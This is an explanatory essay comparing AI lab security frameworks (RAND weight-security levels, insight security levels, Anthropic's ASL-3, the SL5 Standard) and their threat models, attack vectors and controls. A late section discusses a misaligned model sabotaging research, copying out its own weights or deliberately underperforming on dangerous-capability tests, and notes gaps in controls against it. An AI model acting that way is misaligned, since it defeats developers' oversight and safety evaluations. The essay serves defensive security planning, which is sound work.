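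RAND places insiders in OC3, so a company can reach SL2 without being protected against its own employees, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND defines systems at SL1 to SL4 as able to "likely thwart" the matching attackers, but says only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 nobody could achieve SL5, and RAND expected that companies would need help from the national security community to do so.

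The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. The scores can't settle these disagreements because they mostly describe attacks on a company with only basic security, not how much the SL4 measures would reduce an attacker's chances.

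### What stands in for the diagram

The RAND report describes the system through five settings in which a company has to protect a model, such as training and the public service, rather than with a diagram. Most developers have these types of setting, so the list gives little detail about how any particular company connects its machines.

A company can't safely publish a detailed map of its defences, but RAND wanted policymakers and other outsiders to be able to discuss whether those defences are adequate. It also worried that companies left to define their own requirements would reach very different ideas of what good security means. A public scale gives everyone the same reference point, though RAND admits that a company could focus on the scale instead of its own needs.

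A general list can catch what a diagram misses, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on an engineer's spare machine. One of RAND's 38 vectors is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", so a team using the list would have to ask whether such copies exist. RAND scores this vector at 2 even for amateurs and at 5 for both levels of state operation.

It would still have to find them by tracing where the weights go, probably with something like a data-flow diagram.

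Without a diagram, readers may also struggle to see how an attacker might combine several vectors. An intruder might use a malicious prompt to run code on an inference machine, gain wider privileges there and then copy the weights. RAND scores the vectors separately and counts one as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, but how much closer depends on the system's layout. At the example developer, the inference machines hold a complete copy of the weights, so the intruder may be nearly finished after the first step. The same step might achieve little at a company that keeps the weights inside specialised hardware.

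### The same method for insights

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a version of this framework for algorithmic insights. They kept the five operational capacities and nine categories of attack vector, and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Twenty experts contributed, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately.

The new list has 44 vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six as specific to insights:

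- getting someone to reveal an insight in conversation
- exploiting what former employees know
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

Most of these would be useless for copying a terabyte of weights but could be enough to steal a training trick that can be described in two sentences. The other 38 supposedly come from the earlier report, but the two lists don't match line by line. For example, the new list has a separate entry for seduction and no longer includes model distillation, so a company can't reuse its old scores unchanged.

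The experts also rated how well defences would work against the attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared these ratings with the attackers' abilities to find levels that were too weak or too strong. This addresses a weakness of the 2024 scores. The ratings were crude, since each expert answered yes or no and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. Readers also can't follow one vector through the results, as they can with side channels in the earlier report. The text refers readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix is about dividing up information and contains no scores.

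At each level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine defences for every place an insight may be kept, including code, documents and developers' heads. They deliberately don't assign separate controls to each type of insight, such as new architectures or ways to clean data, because the same training recipe may be in all three places. Controls chosen for "training recipes" would either leave out some of those places or cover nearly everything. The company decides which insights are sensitive and how strong an attacker to protect each one against.

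They also drop the five settings, because insights turn up almost anywhere, and focus on the properties of insights and how people steal them. This moves the framework even further from a description of the system.

### Following a recipe between two teams

The system comes up again when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that people know only what they need. In their example, one team at an imaginary company has a secret training recipe. Dr Chen, who works on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

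| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an intruder could get through her account or team |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | she reads the whole recipe in the other team's files | the recipe, and insights from every other team |
| ISL2 | the other team's leader gives her a summary | her own team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | a cleared researcher prepares a summary without the techniques, and software logs the transfer | the same, but repeated requests to other teams would raise an alarm |
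| ISL4 | two people approve a summary marked so that leaks can be traced to her | no more than that, even with control of all her team's servers, because the other team uses separate encryption keys |
| ISL5 | people she doesn't know prepare it in a separate building, and it arrives on a physical drive | no digital route to the other team |

This is a data flow that crosses a trust boundary. The levels differ in how much information crosses the boundary and how closely the company controls that flow. Someone who had diagrammed the two teams and the flow between them could have reached many of the same measures by asking how information might leak.

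Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each company decide where to put the boundaries. If the example developer divided its recipe into four parts and let a different ten of its forty researchers know each part, a rival that hired three of them would get at most three parts. But the researchers would find it harder to see how a change to one part affected the others, which is a serious drawback if their job is to improve the recipe.

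### Why weights and insights may need different levels

Those burdens are one reason to protect weights and insights to different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Moving the insights to level 4 would affect employees' daily lives far more than the company's servers. It would mean strict rules on foreign travel, reports about personal relationships, reviews of social media posts and remote work only from approved places. At level 5, nobody could work on insights remotely, and some staff might live on site.

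The security specialists consulted mostly agreed that strong protection is necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefit justifies the expense. Those from traditional cybersecurity also doubted the value of measures such as soundproof rooms, which those from intelligence mostly considered essential for defending against states.

A company can't really choose the opposite combination, with insights at level 4 and weights at level 2, because each insight level includes the measures from the matching weight level. This is partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. Aschenbrenner argues that the secrets need the strongest protection years before the weights do. A company that followed both his argument and these levels would have to build much of the security for its future weights before it had trained them.

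### How a company chooses its attackers

RAND doesn't say which level a company should reach. Developers try to decide this in their own safety frameworks, which match a model's capabilities and risks to a set of protections. RAND observed in 2024 that these frameworks often defined the protections by the attackers a model should withstand, but didn't yet have concrete plans for the security measures. RAND intended its levels to help developers make those plans.

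Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as the company described it in May 2025, fits this pattern. It applies to models that might substantially help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The asset is the model weights, and the main attackers are sophisticated non-state groups. Anthropic left sophisticated insiders out of scope, so its disagreement with Habryka over how many people count as sophisticated insiders was about how large a gap the company had accepted in its threat model.

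On RAND's scale, those attackers are roughly OC3 without the best-placed insiders. The framework starts from an asset and values it by the harm a thief could do with it, not by the revenue it brings in. A company could therefore give its strongest protection to a research model that no customer has used.

### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, try to turn the top level, SL5, into something a company could build. They published the first draft in March 2026 and updated it in June. By 2028 or 2029, they want developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings, chips with the right protections and a vetted workforce.

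Their threat model names the attackers first, and there is only one level of them: the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The assets come second, in four groups:

- "covered models", which are those a company has decided need this level of protection
- research and software that could help someone else build comparable models
- inputs, which an attacker could use to poison a model or plant a backdoor
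- outputs, which an attacker could use to imitate or reverse-engineer one

Inputs and outputs matter mostly as ways to reach other assets. The list is much broader than the one in the 2024 report, and Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the integrity and availability of these assets as well as their confidentiality. Their scope therefore includes someone who falsifies the example developer's safety evaluations. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national programme, also covers malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. "SL5" now means more than it did in 2024, so a company that claims to have reached it should say which version it means.

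The attack vectors come third, in one sentence that lists insiders, supply chains, physical intrusion, network attacks, side channels and inputs designed to compromise AI systems. They have no feasibility scores, which makes some sense because a company facing the strongest attackers has to assume those attackers can use every vector. But a company that could afford only half the standard would get little help deciding which half matters most, because Thiergart and colleagues set priorities by how long each measure takes to build, not by how much risk it removes.

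### From the attackers to a building

The system comes next, and Thiergart and colleagues give it far more attention than either RAND report does. Their diagrams show a network that companies don't have yet, designed with the attackers already in mind, whereas Microsoft's engineers usually diagram a product they are building and look for flaws in it.

The outer part, the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks. It contains smaller "Weight Enclaves", the only places where software can work directly with the weights of a covered model. Everything that runs in an enclave must first be tested and cryptographically signed. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. A physical limit on its outgoing data should prevent theft of the weights even if other defences fail. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives.

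This design would be impractical for a company that mainly sells access to its models. The 2024 report assumed that models usually need to be available online. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, which would get more and more of a model's value from using it internally. If the example developer chose to use its best model only inside such a network, the customers and their traffic would disappear from that model's diagram, which would remove some of the routes to the asset.

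Thiergart and colleagues turn the design into requirements with an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already follow. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds guidance or fills in its blanks. For example, one control requires organisations to examine data that moves between security domains for "unsanctioned information", a term it leaves them to define. The overlay defines it as adversarial content, such as attempts to poison a model or bypass its safeguards with prompts.

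Training data from the example developer's supplier would then arrive in a staging area physically separate from the company's internal systems. Software would screen it and quarantine anything suspicious, and people would review all or a sample of the quarantined data. Only data that passed could go on to data preparation. A team that began with the diagram would probably also put a check on this flow, since it crosses a trust boundary.

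However, the check may not work. Thiergart and colleagues say the best available methods for detecting such content are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, the only kind in their threat model. They require companies to invest in better detection but acknowledge that the necessary breakthroughs may not come. Two other uncertainties could change the design. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. And if encrypted links between distant sites aren't safe enough, training one model across several data centres may be impossible, because so much data would have to travel on drives.

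A finished document doesn't necessarily follow the order in which people did the work. The SL5 Task Force's standard opens with attackers, but *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the project, lists clarifying the threat and mapping the attack surface as a single early step, followed by comparing current security with SL5 and building prototypes. The task force therefore planned to study attackers and the system at about the same time.

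### When the asset is also the attacker

Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model among the attackers, as a distinct form of insider threat. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It might sabotage the company's research or copy its own weights outside the company's control.

The model is then the most valuable asset and a possible attacker. It is also part of the system, since the inference process runs it. A team that sorts everything into these three groups will have to put the model in all of them.

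Some defences work whether the model is the asset or the attacker. A limit on data leaving the enclave would hinder both a spy copying the weights and a model trying to send out its own. Thiergart and colleagues have this sort of overlap in mind when they say that defences against states cover much of the danger from misaligned models. Their draft has no measures specifically for such models, though they expect later versions to address the problem more directly.

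Other defences carry over less well. The standard relies heavily on vetting, including interviews with employees and the people who know them, and there is no obvious equivalent for a model. Requiring two people to approve an action still helps, but less if they depend on the model to explain what they are approving. A company that distrusts an employee can take away that person's access to the weights, but it can't run a model without its weights, so it has to restrict what the model's outputs can affect. The standard does some of this by having model-written experiments run in confined environments outside the enclaves.

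The scale of attackers also doesn't fit an AI model well. The closest match is the lone insider in OC3, who has good access but few resources. A model might have similar access, but the company could be running thousands of copies with the same aims, so treating it as one disgruntled employee could badly underestimate the threat.

Someone who starts from assets will ask what others could do to such a model, and someone who starts from attackers will probably ask who wants it. Both could easily forget to ask what the model might do to the company. Starting from a diagram of the system can help, but only if the team draws the model separately from the software that runs it and puts a trust boundary between them. The example developer's diagram shows both as a single inference process.

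With that change, the team would treat the model's outputs as data from a party it doesn't fully trust. The team might also notice that a model could make a test of dangerous abilities give a false result by deliberately doing badly on it, even if nobody tampered with the records.

A model can also leak secrets without having any aims of its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list coding assistants as an attack vector because an assistant that has read the whole codebase might reveal one team's secrets to another. Their level 4 forbids assistants that run on outside machines, which protects against leaks to the supplier but doesn't by itself stop an internal assistant from leaking secrets between teams.

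### The proposals side by side

The proposals use all three perspectives, but they leave different parts of the work to the company.

| Proposal | First step | Later steps | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | one asset, the weights | five levels of attacker; 38 vectors; feasibility scores; SL1 to SL5 | covers only theft; no diagram of a particular company; no scores against improved defences |
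| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | one class of asset, algorithmic insights | the same attackers; 44 vectors; ratings of attacks and defences; ISL1 to ISL5 | covers mainly loss of secrecy; no published table of scores; the company must choose the sensitive insights and the compartments |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | what a model could help a thief do | attackers in scope; controls to protect the weights | leaves out sophisticated insiders |
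| Thiergart and colleagues | attackers at OC5 | four groups of assets; six kinds of vector; network and building design; controls | no ranking of vectors; unreliable screening of outside data; doubts about private vetting; nothing specific to misaligned models |
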